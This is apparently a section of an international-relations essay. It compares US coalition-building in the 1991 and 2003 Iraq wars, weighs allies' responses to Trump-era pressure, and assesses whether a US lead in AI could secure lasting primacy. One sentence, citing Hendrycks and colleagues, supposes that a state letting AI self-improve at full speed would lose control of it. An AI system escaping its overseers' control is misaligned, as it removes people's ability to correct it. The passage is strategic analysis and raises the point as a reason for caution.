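Ikenberry predicted in 2003 that other states would resist more as the United States turned away from agreed rules. He did not expect them to form a hostile bloc, even if American policy antagonised them as it had over Iraq, because he thought war among the major democracies had become unthinkable. Wohlforth's explanation also predicts no bloc, so the useful evidence is in smaller decisions, such as whether allies still host American bases, share intelligence, buy American weapons and join American sanctions. A lasting decline across several of these, with the American lead intact, would support Ikenberry over Wohlforth. A quarrel over one policy would not, because both expect such quarrels.

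Rearmament by allies is ambiguous evidence of balancing against the United States. An ally that has lost faith in American promises may buy more weapons because it fears a third country, and those weapons may strengthen the common defence. It would be stronger evidence if allies paid to replace American systems that still worked well, or made defence agreements that deliberately excluded the United States. Even then, they might fear abandonment more than domination. Ikenberry's theory covers both fears, but only the fear of domination gives an ally a reason to balance against the United States.

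The second situation, in which the American lead shrinks, tests the explanation based on institutions. If states had put up with American leadership only because resisting it was too hard, some should start to oppose it as resistance becomes easier. If members of American alliances stay close anyway, the difficulty of resisting was probably not what had held them back. But a shrinking lead usually means that another state is growing stronger, and its neighbours may fear it. Japan might stay close to the United States because it fears China, which Walt's theory explains without reference to institutions. A country such as New Zealand, with no dangerous neighbour and little immediate need of protection, would give clearer evidence.

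## What does a leading state lose when it acts without others' consent?

The United States fought Iraq in 1991 with the approval of the UN Security Council and again in 2003 without it. Other states gave far less help in the second war, even though the US material lead, measured by its share of the great powers' military spending, had grown. This suggests that a material lead is not enough to bring other states' help.

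### Two wars against Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and that November the Security Council authorised member states to drive it out. In *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, Conahan (1991) told Congress on behalf of its auditing agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), that 36 countries had sent forces or support units to the region. Non-US troops numbered 259,700 at their peak, nearly a third of the total force, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Gulf War Veterans* (2001).

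Other governments pledged the United States about $54 billion towards the Gulf War, which added about $61 billion to its military costs. By April 1992 they had delivered $53.7 billion in cash and supplies, according to GAO's *Operations Desert Shield/Storm*. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010) puts the net cost to American taxpayers at $4.7 billion. Both cost figures leave out the pay and upkeep of forces that the United States would have kept anyway. Conahan estimated that the operation cost more than $100 billion with those included.

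In 2003 only Britain, Australia and Poland openly joined the US invasion of Iraq, although Denmark probably sent special forces. Italy and Spain moved troops to the region but kept them out of the first attack. Carney (2011), in *Allied Participation in Operation Iraqi Freedom*, a history published by the US Army, says the lack of a UN resolution deterred other countries.

The United States also now paid some of its partners, whereas allies had paid it in 1991. Christoff (2007), in *Stabilizing and Rebuilding Iraq*, calculated that the United States had spent about $1.5 billion to transport, feed, equip and otherwise support the forces of 20 countries. Nearly $1 billion of this went to Poland and the contingents under Polish command.

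| | 1991 | 2003 and after |
|---|---|---|
| UN authority to attack | Yes | No, though the Council authorised the occupation force in October 2003 |
| Countries sending forces | 36 | 3 openly joined the invasion; 33 had troops in Iraq by December 2003 |
| Foreign troops | 259,700 at peak (32% of the total) | Nearly 50,000 in April 2003; 12,600 in May 2007 (8%) |
| Military cost | $61 billion | $715 billion by 2010 |
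| Payments | Allies pledged $54 billion to the United States | The United States spent $1.5 billion on partners' forces |

The later contingents could do less than their headcounts suggest. Several governments confined their soldiers to base, and Carney describes Japanese engineers who worked under such tight rules that planners paired them with Dutch troops who could fight.

Britain, the closest US ally, had about 45,000 troops in the Gulf in 1991 and about 46,000 in 2003. The difference in allied troops between the two wars came from countries with weaker ties to Washington. In 1991, about 90,000 soldiers came from countries other than the United States, Britain and the Gulf monarchies, including 33,600 from Egypt and 14,500 from Syria. In April 2003, the equivalent figure was a few thousand. International approval seems to matter most to governments that could easily have stayed out.

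### Turkey's refusal

The Bush administration wanted to station 62,000 troops in Turkey so that it could invade Iraq from the north as well as the south. It offered Turkey $6 billion in aid, part of which could have supported $24 billion in loan guarantees. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2003) reports that the motion to admit the troops fell three votes short in Turkey's parliament on 1 March. Turkey's president, Ahmet Necdet Sezer, had argued that the constitution allowed foreign troops into the country only with "international legitimacy", and that a new Security Council resolution would provide it.

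The vote was so close that a UN resolution could easily have changed the result, but so could several other things. The governing party let its members vote as they liked. Many of them feared that the war would create an independent Kurdish state in Iraq, and public opinion was overwhelmingly hostile. The army, which had great influence, declined to endorse the plan before the vote. When its chief of staff spoke in favour three days later, some members of parliament said they would now support a new motion.

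On 20 March 2003, Turkey's parliament agreed to let American aircraft cross Turkish airspace but not use Turkish air bases, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq*. In 1991 Turkey had let them bomb Iraq from its base at Incirlik. The United States lost a northern ground front because of the refusal, but its troops still took Baghdad on 9 April. Turkey received $1 billion in aid instead of $6 billion.

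### How much of the difference was consent?

The two wars had different aims. In 1991 the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped, while in 2003 the United States overthrew Iraq's government and occupied the country. The first war ended within weeks of the first air strikes, and the second lasted for years. Iraq was also more frightening in 1991, when it had just conquered one oil-rich neighbour and had an army on the border of another.

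Much of the money came from states that feared Iraq. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates pledged about $37 billion, more than two thirds of the total, and would have had good reason to pay even without a UN resolution. Japan and Germany, which together pledged $16.6 billion, are better evidence that approval mattered, because Iraq did not threaten either. Japan described its largest pledge as support for the multinational forces, not for the United States alone, and gave $700 million of it to other countries. But both relied on American protection, and paying let them help without sending troops into combat. Washington also paid for some of the other support by forgiving $7 billion of Egypt's debt.

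The Security Council approved the first war partly because the war's aims were narrow and the aggression was plain. Those features would have made governments more willing to help even without approval, so approval was not an independent cause of their help either.

A comparison within the second war avoids some of these problems. On 16 October 2003 the Council passed Resolution 1511, which authorised a multinational force in Iraq. This late approval had at most a small effect, although Carney calls it key to the coalition's growth because it gave the effort international legitimacy. Twenty countries sent contingents after major combat ended in May, but several arrived before the resolution passed, and the foreign force grew only from about 21,000 to 25,000. France, Germany and Russia voted for the resolution but announced the same day that they would provide neither troops nor extra money.

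Most of the Iraq war's cost came from the decision to occupy the country, and little of it from the lack of foreign money. In 2011 prices, the Congressional Research Service puts the cost of the Gulf War at $102 billion and that of the Iraq war at $784 billion up to 2010, although the Iraq figure uses a broader definition of war spending. If other governments had contributed as much as they did in 1991, about $90 billion in 2011 prices, the United States would still have paid almost $700 billion.

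Consent might have affected that decision, however. George H. W. Bush had kept the 1991 war within its UN mandate, but in 2003 his son's administration had less need to persuade anyone. The greatest loss from acting without consent may have been the partners who could have insisted on a smaller war.

### Why the Security Council so often agreed

The Council's approval depends partly on American power. The Council passed two binding resolutions between 1977 and the Gulf War, and 304 between 1990 and 2004. In the symposium that Simms introduced, Voeten attributes this jump partly to what bargaining theorists call an outside option, which is what a party can do if talks fail. The United States could often act alone or through NATO, and other members knew it.

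Suppose, as an invented example, that outcomes range from 0, where nothing changes, to 10, where the United States gets everything it wants, and that Russia prefers 0. If the United States cannot act alone, Russia vetoes every proposal in the Security Council. Now suppose the United States can achieve 8 by acting alone, but would lose the equivalent of 3 in foreign money, troops and goodwill. Acting alone is then worth 5 to the United States, so it gains from any resolution above 5. A Russian veto would lead to 8, so Russia gains from any resolution below 8. Both prefer a resolution at 6 or 7 to a veto.

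The record therefore supports both accounts of the American order. Russia gives way because the United States is strong enough to act anyway, as Wohlforth's account would suggest. The United States compromises because it loses something when it acts without approval, as Ikenberry and Finnemore argue. If it lost nothing, it would reject anything below 8 and have no reason to consult the Council.

Agreement can also fail in this example if Washington insists on 8, because Russia then gains nothing by voting yes. France faced a similar choice in January 2003, once it knew the war would go ahead regardless. Voeten suggests two other reasons for the failures to agree over Kosovo and Iraq. Some governments that had been weak just after the Cold War had become harder to pay off, and American diplomacy may have been clumsy.

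He contrasts the Council with the UN General Assembly, where most resolutions are symbolic and the United States applies less pressure and almost never gets its way. Votes in the Council therefore reflect American leverage as well as other governments' opinions. The rise from two resolutions to 304 also overstates the effect of unipolarity, because the end of the Cold War removed many of the disputes that had led to vetoes.

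### When foreign opinion matters

Governments may go along with an unpopular American policy until their own voters punish them for it. Goldsmith and Horiuchi, in *In Search of Soft Power* (2012), tested whether public opinion abroad affects what governments do for the United States. They combined opinion surveys covering 58 countries with those countries' foreign policy decisions in 2003, and used regression to estimate the effect of opinion while holding material power constant.

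Public opinion of American foreign policy had a large effect on whether governments committed troops to Iraq. The effects on policy towards the International Criminal Court and on votes in the General Assembly were statistically significant but small. *In search of soft power* attributes the difference to how much the public cares about each issue. Most voters notice when their country goes to war, but few follow General Assembly votes.

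The result helps reconcile Finnemore with Brooks and Wohlforth. Losing approval can matter a lot in a war that dominates the news but very little in a technical negotiation. However, the study covers only one unusual year, and governments may also have influenced voters, since a leader who plans to send troops has reason to persuade the public first.

Spain shows how public opinion can have a delayed effect. Its government supported the invasion although most Spaniards opposed it. The governing party lost the election of March 2004, three days after terrorists bombed trains in Madrid, and the new government withdrew Spain's 1,300 troops sooner than Washington expected. Honduras and the Dominican Republic soon withdrew too. Christoff reports that by May 2007 the number of contributing countries had dropped from 33 to 25, which officials attributed to completed missions, domestic politics and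 worsening security.

UN approval also affects opinion inside the United States. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter (2004) compared past crises and found that the usual rise in a president's approval rating was up to nine percentage points larger when the Security Council supported the action. But the Council may have supported actions that Americans would have liked anyway. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly varying what people are told. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Joseph Grieco and colleagues (2011) asked Americans about an imagined intervention in East Timor and found that endorsement by international bodies raised support mainly among people who valued such bodies but had little confidence in the president.

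Some Americans asked about a hypothetical war seem to treat the UN as an independent check on a leader they do not trust. That makes UN approval useful to a president at home, but their answers are weak evidence of how a foreign government would respond to a real request for bases.

### Squeezing the allies since 2025

The Iraq war was a single policy, and the Bush administration later tried to repair relations with its critics. Since January 2025 the second Trump administration has dropped restraint in many areas at once. It has used tariffs against allies, raised doubts about whether it would protect them militarily, and even made claims on their territory. In February 2026 two articles in *Foreign Affairs* reached opposite conclusions about the results.

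Walt (2026), in *The Predatory Hegemon*, argues that the United States now tries to get the larger share of every exchange, with allies as well as rivals. He defines a predatory hegemon as one that prefers a deal that benefits it and harms its partner to one in which both gain but the partner gains more. He accepts that this may work for a time, because allies cannot quickly replace American markets and protection. In the long run, he expects them to depend less on the United States, which would reduce American influence. He does not predict a large opposing coalition, because he thinks the United States is too strong and too well placed geographically.

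Walt also points out that threatening to abandon an ally eventually stops working, because the ally stops believing the threat if Washington never leaves, and Washington has nothing left to threaten if it does. One-sided deals are also hard to enforce. China never bought all the American goods it promised in 2020 to buy, and a government that has pressed dozens of countries into separate deals has to monitor each deal.

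Mohan (2026), in *The Multipolar Delusion*, replies in effect that any long-run losses have yet to appear. He holds that the world still has one pole, and that the first year of Trump's second term showed how little other states could do about it. The European Union accepted higher tariffs, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and the American seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 met little resistance. Mohan accepts that allies are arming and looking for other trading partners, but thinks they will depend on the United States for many years.

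The two disagree more about the likely effects of states' behaviour than about the behaviour itself. Both expect states to accommodate Washington for now and to hedge somewhat, making alternative arrangements without breaking with it. The useful evidence is therefore whether this hedging has reduced American leverage.

### What other states have done

In trade, the early results favour Mohan. EU leaders accepted a one-sided agreement in July 2025, partly to keep American support for Ukraine. Mohan's claim that only China retaliated against that year's tariffs is slightly too strong, because Canada imposed tariffs on American goods in March before lifting most of them in September. China did better by restricting exports of rare-earth elements, which American manufacturers could not easily replace. Brazil also held out, refusing to pardon its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, despite a 40%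 tariff. Washington removed part of that tariff in November, after food prices rose in the United States.

Walt points to new agreements that leave the United States out. Canada aims to double its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, and the EU has signed deals with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur. Some of these deals would have happened anyway. The EU and Mercosur began negotiating in 1999, so American tariffs can at most have sped up the end of the talks. Agreements also create opportunities to trade elsewhere, which firms may take years to use.

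NATO members promised in June 2025 to raise military and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. They were complying with the Trump administration's demand for higher spending, but the increase could also make Europe less dependent on the United States. The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology*, a 2026 essay arguing that American power is in decline, cites a McKinsey estimate that core European defence spending has doubled since 2019. Most of that increase began before 2025, and the obvious reason for it is Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

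The rules on what Europeans buy are better evidence of distrust of Washington than the spending totals. In May 2025 the EU set up a €150 billion loan fund for weapons. At least 65% of the cost of components must generally come from the EU, Ukraine or a few closely linked countries. This favours European over American suppliers, although a wish to support local industry could also explain it. In December 2025 an assessment by Denmark's military intelligence service warned that the United States no longer ruled out using force, even against allies. Trump had repeatedly said that he wanted Greenland, which belongs to the Danish kingdom.

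Recent UN votes fit the pattern that Voeten found. On 24 February 2025 the General Assembly passed a European-backed resolution on Ukraine by 93 votes to 18, although the United States voted against it. The same day the Security Council passed an American resolution that did not blame Russia for the war. Britain and France could have vetoed it but abstained. In November 2025 China and Russia criticised an American resolution on Gaza but also let it pass. Pressure can work in the Assembly too, where support for the yearly resolution against the American embargo on Cuba fell from 187 votes in 2024 to 165 in 2025 after American lobbying.

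Public opinion has moved as Walt expects. He cites a Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries, published in July 2025. People in eight countries viewed the United States more favourably than China, people in seven preferred China, and people in the other nine rated the two about equally. Views of the United States had worsened and views of China had improved. But Pew finished its interviews in April 2025, before most of the trade deals and long before the war with Iran. If Goldsmith and Horiuchi are right, such opinions will affect policy mainly on issues that voters notice.

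### The war with Iran

Both *Foreign Affairs* articles appeared before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, so the war is a new test of their arguments. Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026), in *The Unipolar Delusion*, reply to Mohan by citing the war's results. American and Israeli forces badly damaged Iran's defences and missiles, but Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. A memorandum of 15 June reopened the strait without settling the wider conflict.

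Gulf states cooperated with the American operations, as Mohan would expect. Iran then attacked them for it, and Gvalia and Lebanidze report that the Gulf states began to hedge. These governments seem to have worried more about the danger of helping the United States than about whether the war had international approval. The United States also moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf, which gave South Korea a reason to doubt American protection.

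China did not take over the American role in the Gulf. Mohan could cite this as proof that the United States has no replacement. *Power without Ideology* instead interprets China's limited response as acceptance that each great power will dominate its own region. Kagan argues in his interview with Czin and Hass that China had no urgent need to act because its own oil was still getting out.

### How quickly could the costs arrive?

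Walt and Mohan could both be right if leverage declines slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restrained leader gains 10 a year from its partners. A leader that squeezes them gains 15 in the first year, but they cut their dependence by 15% a year and its gains fall in proportion. From the fourth year it gains less each year than the restrained leader, and by the seventh it has gained less in total. If the partners cut their dependence by only 5% a year, its annual gains fall behind in the ninth year and its total gains in the nineteenth. In both cases, a president who squeezed partners for a single four-year term would gain more than a restrained one.

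Nobody has measured the real rate, and less than two years of evidence is too little to establish it. It probably also differs by field. An exporter can find some new customers within a year or two, but a country that relies on American aircraft, satellites and intelligence may need decades to replace them.

On the present record, a leading state that acts without others' consent loses some things immediately. In 2003 the United States lost allied contributions of troops and money, as well as a northern front against Iraq. Since 2025 its immediate losses have been smaller, because most partners have chosen to pay for continued access and protection. If there is a lasting loss, it will come from the alternatives those partners are building. No opposing coalition has formed in either period, which is consistent with both Walt's forecast and Mohan's.

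A change of policy in Washington would help show how lasting the damage is. Mohan named a Democratic victory in the 2026 midterms as one thing that might restrain Trump. Kagan doubts that even a Democratic president in 2029 could quickly restore the old American role, because both parties now have strong isolationist wings and the tariffs will be hard to remove. He also expects Japan to become more independent and better armed. An ally that has already paid for its own weapons and supply lines is unlikely to give them up just because a friendlier president has taken office.

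## Which of these foundations would a lead in AI supply?

Since 2006 China has closed much of the American lead in economic output and military spending, but the United States is still clearly ahead in AI. Some people in the industry hope that this lead could restore the American primacy of the 1990s and make it last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that a durable advantage in AI might give democracies an "eternal 1991".

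### What the lead consists of

An AI lead consists mainly of computer chips, the models that companies train on them, the researchers who design the models, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

The American lead is largest in chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, is likely to produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia. Smuggling has made up some of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips accounted for roughly a third of China's total computing power by the end of 2025.

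The lead in models is smaller and less steady. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, American companies have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. In the spring of 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged that the best Chinese model was about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, the programming of what a website's users see.

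By December the Americans were well ahead again on at least one measure. 祁 (2026), an AI entrepreneur, reports in the commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the top American model scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model scored 47 and came twelfth.

The United States has no clear lead in home-grown talent. TIME cites an analysis of authors at a major AI conference, which found that China produces far more top researchers, although many go to work in the United States. More than half of the researchers behind R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in 2025, had never left China to study or work.

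The use of AI in AI research is the newest part of the lead and the hardest to measure. 祁 describes a November 2026 study in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought the main cause was probably Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but it could not rule out other causes.

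If only one side speeds up, a short lead grows quickly. Suppose Chinese laboratories start seven months behind and keep to the old pace, while American ones work at 1.9 times that pace. After a year the Americans have made nearly 23 months' worth of progress at the old rate and the Chinese have made 12, so the gap has grown to about 18 months. If the Chinese laboratories speed up just as much, the gap stays at seven months of progress at the old rate, which they can cover in less than four months. METR's estimate is for one company, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

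### Decisive strategic advantage

In theory, a state could get so far ahead in AI that no other state could check it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. The United States did not have such an advantage in the 1990s, because Russia could still have destroyed American cities.

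*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains how AI might provide such an advantage. In its example, 10,000 copies of an AI work around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. A rival that started a few months behind might then never catch up. The result could be superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

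Superintelligence would in turn speed up weapons research. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two results. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower others in any conflict that stayed below the nuclear level. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, for instance by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by intercepting every missile. They do not recommend trying for a monopoly, because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt and think a state that let AI improve itself at full speed would probably lose control of it. A state that lost control of its AI would have no lead on which to base an order.

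The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI can defeat nuclear retaliation. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could test in advance.

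Even a very capable attacker has poor odds of destroying every target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has to destroy 200 targets and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, its chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. For a 95% chance, it would need a success rate of about 99.974% per target.

The attacker would do better if the whole force shared one weakness, such as a flaw in the command network. This is why cyberattacks matter so much to the case for a decisive advantage. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now, and that an attack on a command network would probably disable it only temporarily.

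Defence has similar problems. An opponent can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle a bomb in by sea. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could move some to Lake Baikal and the United States could move some to Lake Superior. A state does not need superintelligence to take any of these steps, though it does need time and warning.

Fearon also argues that nuclear weapons break the usual link between wealth and conquest. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population about 7% the size of America's, but its arsenal makes an invasion extremely dangerous. He compares older great-power wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares nuclear confrontations to auctions, which the side that cares more can win by accepting greater risk. Even enormous AI-driven growth would not let the United States safely take over a nuclear-armed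 rival.

Fearon's case against a strategic monopoly is persuasive, though he cannot rule out weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Dominance below the nuclear level is compatible with his argument, and he accepts that better targeting and hacking could help the leader against states without nuclear weapons. That would extend the American military position of the 1990s. It would also give weak and isolated states more reason to want a nuclear deterrent, an incentive that Monteiro used to explain several of that period's conflicts.

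### The conditions for a stable lead

A material lead discourages rivalry only if other governments can see it and roughly agree on its size. They can see the chips, because large data centres show up in satellite pictures and trade leaves customs records. It is much harder to see what a country can do with those chips. The Kimi model ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index before the firm revised its tests in October to include more real engineering and research tasks, and twelfth afterwards. That same month, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the smallest on record.

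These figures can all be accurate because they measure different things. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464 on Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. That gap means people would choose the American answer about 56 times in 100. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a larger gap in hacking. But CAISI rated Kimi K3's hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, so the measurement is uncertain even for the skill that would matter most in a conflict.

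Secrecy adds to the problem. Companies restrict access to some of their most capable models, and military AI often looks just like civilian AI. Sarah Kreps, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, thinks the greatest danger may come from a long period in which governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Wohlforth expected a clear lead to reduce miscalculation, but an AI lead could increase it because each side could find a test on which it was doing well.

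A stable lead also has to be broad. An AI lead starts out narrow, because a country needs factories, power stations and trained soldiers to turn a model's text, code and designs into strength. Fearon expects delays at each stage, and thinks the greatest military gains may go to whichever state reorganises its defence industry best. China has more room to compensate here than in chips. 祁 points to its huge manufacturing base, which could supply the data and practical settings for better robots.

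Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, can help in judging how broad the effects of AI might become. It holds that a clear lead keeps the peace, and that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leading state. In this theory, power comes from population, economic productivity and a government's ability to mobilise resources. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that AI acts on these sources of power, so scholars should not treat it as one more separate capability. Its argument is conceptual, but a simple projection shows what it implies.

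If the American economy is 1.5 times the size of China's and grows by 2% a year while China's grows by 4.5%, China catches up in about 17 years. If AI adds two percentage points to growth in both countries, the date hardly changes. If only the United States gains the two points, China needs about 85 years, and if only China gains them, it needs about nine. On this theory, having the best model matters less than using AI widely across the economy. Acceptance matters too, because the theory allows a challenger content with the existing order to overtake the leader peacefully, as the United States overtook Britain.

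The lead in models is easy to erode. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The Next Web reports that private spending on AI in the United States is 23 times China's, but the American lead in performance was then under three percentage points. Chinese companies have narrowed the gap partly through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in February that groups linked to three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The companies have not confirmed all the details, and nobody can say how much they gained.

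Spies could take a shorter route by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

Chips are much harder to copy than models. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much specialised memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The lead in chips should therefore last years, while a lead in models has usually lasted months. If AI research comes to depend mainly on running many copies of a strong model, the lead in chips may start to protect the lead in models. 祁 expects something like this, because American companies are blocking distillation while using their own models more in research, but he says there is not yet enough evidence that a lasting gap has formed.

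The American government also does not own most of the lead. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government can buy what these companies make and can order them to withhold it, as Washington did in June 2026. But the companies also answer to shareholders and customers, and they sell to buyers whose countries Washington may want to pressure. Patell and Guest point out that other states may not distinguish between the companies and the government. Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program at the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

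Finally, other states have to be able to tolerate the leader's power. Distance made American power less frightening, but a cyberattack can cross an ocean in moments. Nuclear weapons also made it easier for Russia and China to accept American primacy. An AI lead large enough to threaten those weapons would remove one of the main reasons they felt safe, which America's larger military and economic lead in the 1990s did not do. Brooks and Wohlforth's argument that resistance falls as a lead grows may therefore not apply to AI.

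### How 1991 differs

An AI lead does not bring alliances or rules. In 1991 the United States already led NATO, had security treaties across East Asia, and had worked with its partners in the main economic institutions for more than forty years. Its relative power then jumped because the Soviet Union fell apart, not because of a visible American push for supremacy. Most of the governments that mattered already knew what the United States was like as a leader.

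A lead in AI would come from a race that both sides can see. Each has reason to fear what the other would do if it won, and may consider preventive action. The winner would gain a windfall of power, much as the winners of major wars do in Ikenberry's theory. But a major war also leaves defeated enemies and exhausted allies, who need a settlement. After a breakthrough in AI, the rivals would be undefeated and still armed, and there would be no established body to settle how the winner could use its advantage.

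The American monopoly on nuclear weapons may be a closer parallel. It lasted only from 1945 to 1949, partly because Soviet spies obtained American designs. During those years the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and the monopoly did not prevent it from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The American promise to protect Western Europe, made through NATO in 1949, has outlived the monopoly by more than 75 years. This is one case, and fear of the Soviet Union did much to hold NATO together, but the case suggests that a brief technical lead can help to found an order if the leader uses it to provide something that other states want to keep.

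### Access as a reward and a threat

The nearest equivalent in AI might be access to the best models. In 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy (2026) reports in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that less than two weeks later the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of Mythos and of Fable, a more limited public version. The government also restricted the release of OpenAI's newest model, but later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

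A leader can offer access to its models as a benefit of membership, as the United States offered its partners protection and a large market after 1945, or it can threaten to take access away. In Hurd's terms, the offer appeals to self-interest, and the threat can become coercion once a country depends on the models. The value of either depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and the cheap or open alternatives. If free models are four months behind, an ally that loses access is set back about four months. The threat would be far more serious if the gap grew to several years.

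Access binds the leader much less than an alliance does. Closing a military base takes months or years, and both governments have officials who will argue against it. Washington closed access to Mythos with one instruction. For access to bind the leader in Ikenberry's sense, partners would need either a right to it that a president could not cancel overnight or the means to run the models themselves.

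An AI lead is also a weak source of legitimacy. Other states might come to respect a leader that shared new medicines or cheaper energy, but their respect would depend on the leader's behavior rather than the quality of its models. A leader might try to create that respect directly through mass persuasion, but Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could persuade large majorities of whatever its owner wanted, and expects propaganda to leave people more divided and more suspicious.

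### The bargain when a leader needs less

Ikenberry's bargain gives a leader a material reason to seek consent, and AI could weaken that reason. In the earlier example, cooperation yields 100 a year, or 80 without agreed rules, and a leader that expects to grow weaker can accept an equal split.

If a lead in AI lets the leader permanently take 70% of what remains, the leader insists on at least 56% and the equal split fails. The others would get only 24 a year on their own, so they would still accept the leader taking up to 76%.

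AI might also remove the 20 that the two sides lose. It could let the leader watch other states and enforce demands on them with few resources, and it could replace some of the foreign troops, money and skills that the leader would otherwise have to ask for. The leader could then take 70 of the full 100 without any agreement, so it would demand at least that much. The others would get 30 whether or not they agreed, so neither side would gain anything from an agreement.

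Let r be the share that the leader takes without rules, and w the fraction of the total that is lost when the others do not consent. Without a deal, the leader gets r(1 − w) and the others get (1 − r)(1 − w). Both sides gain from any deal that gives the leader a share between r(1 − w) and 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), a range of width w. A stronger leader moves this range in its own favour, but the range disappears only if the others' refusal destroys nothing, so a change in w matters more than a change in r.

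| Leader's position | Loss if others refuse | Lowest share the leader accepts | Highest share the others allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to weaken | 20 | 44% | 64% |
| Expects to stay ahead | 20 | 56% | 76% |
| Expects to stay ahead | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Expects to stay ahead | 30 | 49% | 79% |

In the last row, the other states can do more damage by refusing, perhaps because they supply parts the leader cannot make. The leader would again accept an equal split, although it would still bargain for more. The value of consent therefore depends on how much the leader needs other states, which a large lead in AI does not by itself determine.

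### What the leader still needs from abroad

In late 2026 the United States still depends on foreign companies for much of its AI hardware. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American AI data centres. That manufacturer depends on lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory.

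Some of the needs give rivals leverage. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to China to restart Chinese shipments of vital materials. China thus loosened American control of chips, the strongest part of the lead. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption in chip supplies as the United States, so a complete break would probably hurt China more.

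AI companies also need power, sites and money, and the Gulf states have offered all three. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Foreign customers help pay for the chips, and foreign researchers matter too. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a large fraction of the researchers in any American crash programme to build superintelligence would have to be Chinese nationals.

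AI might eventually reduce some of these needs. Amadori and colleagues report that believers in a decisive lead expect AI to ease shortages of computing power and energy, for example by designing better chips and speeding up their production. But new factories, mines and power stations would take years longer than better designs. During those years other states would keep some bargaining power, and the leader would have a reason to negotiate with them.

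A leader in AI would not have to offer terms to every country, however. The postwar bargain covered many countries because the United States wanted bases, markets and political support in many places. For its most important needs, an AI leader would depend on only a few suppliers, among them Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the Gulf states. It could treat those few well and still have little reason to seek the consent of countries that have nothing to withhold.

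## Would rivals resist an AI lead, and could promises of restraint reassure them?

A country that has nothing an AI leader needs cannot bargain with it. A strong rival can instead try to stop the leader before its lead is complete, so a growing lead is more likely to provoke resistance than a complete one.

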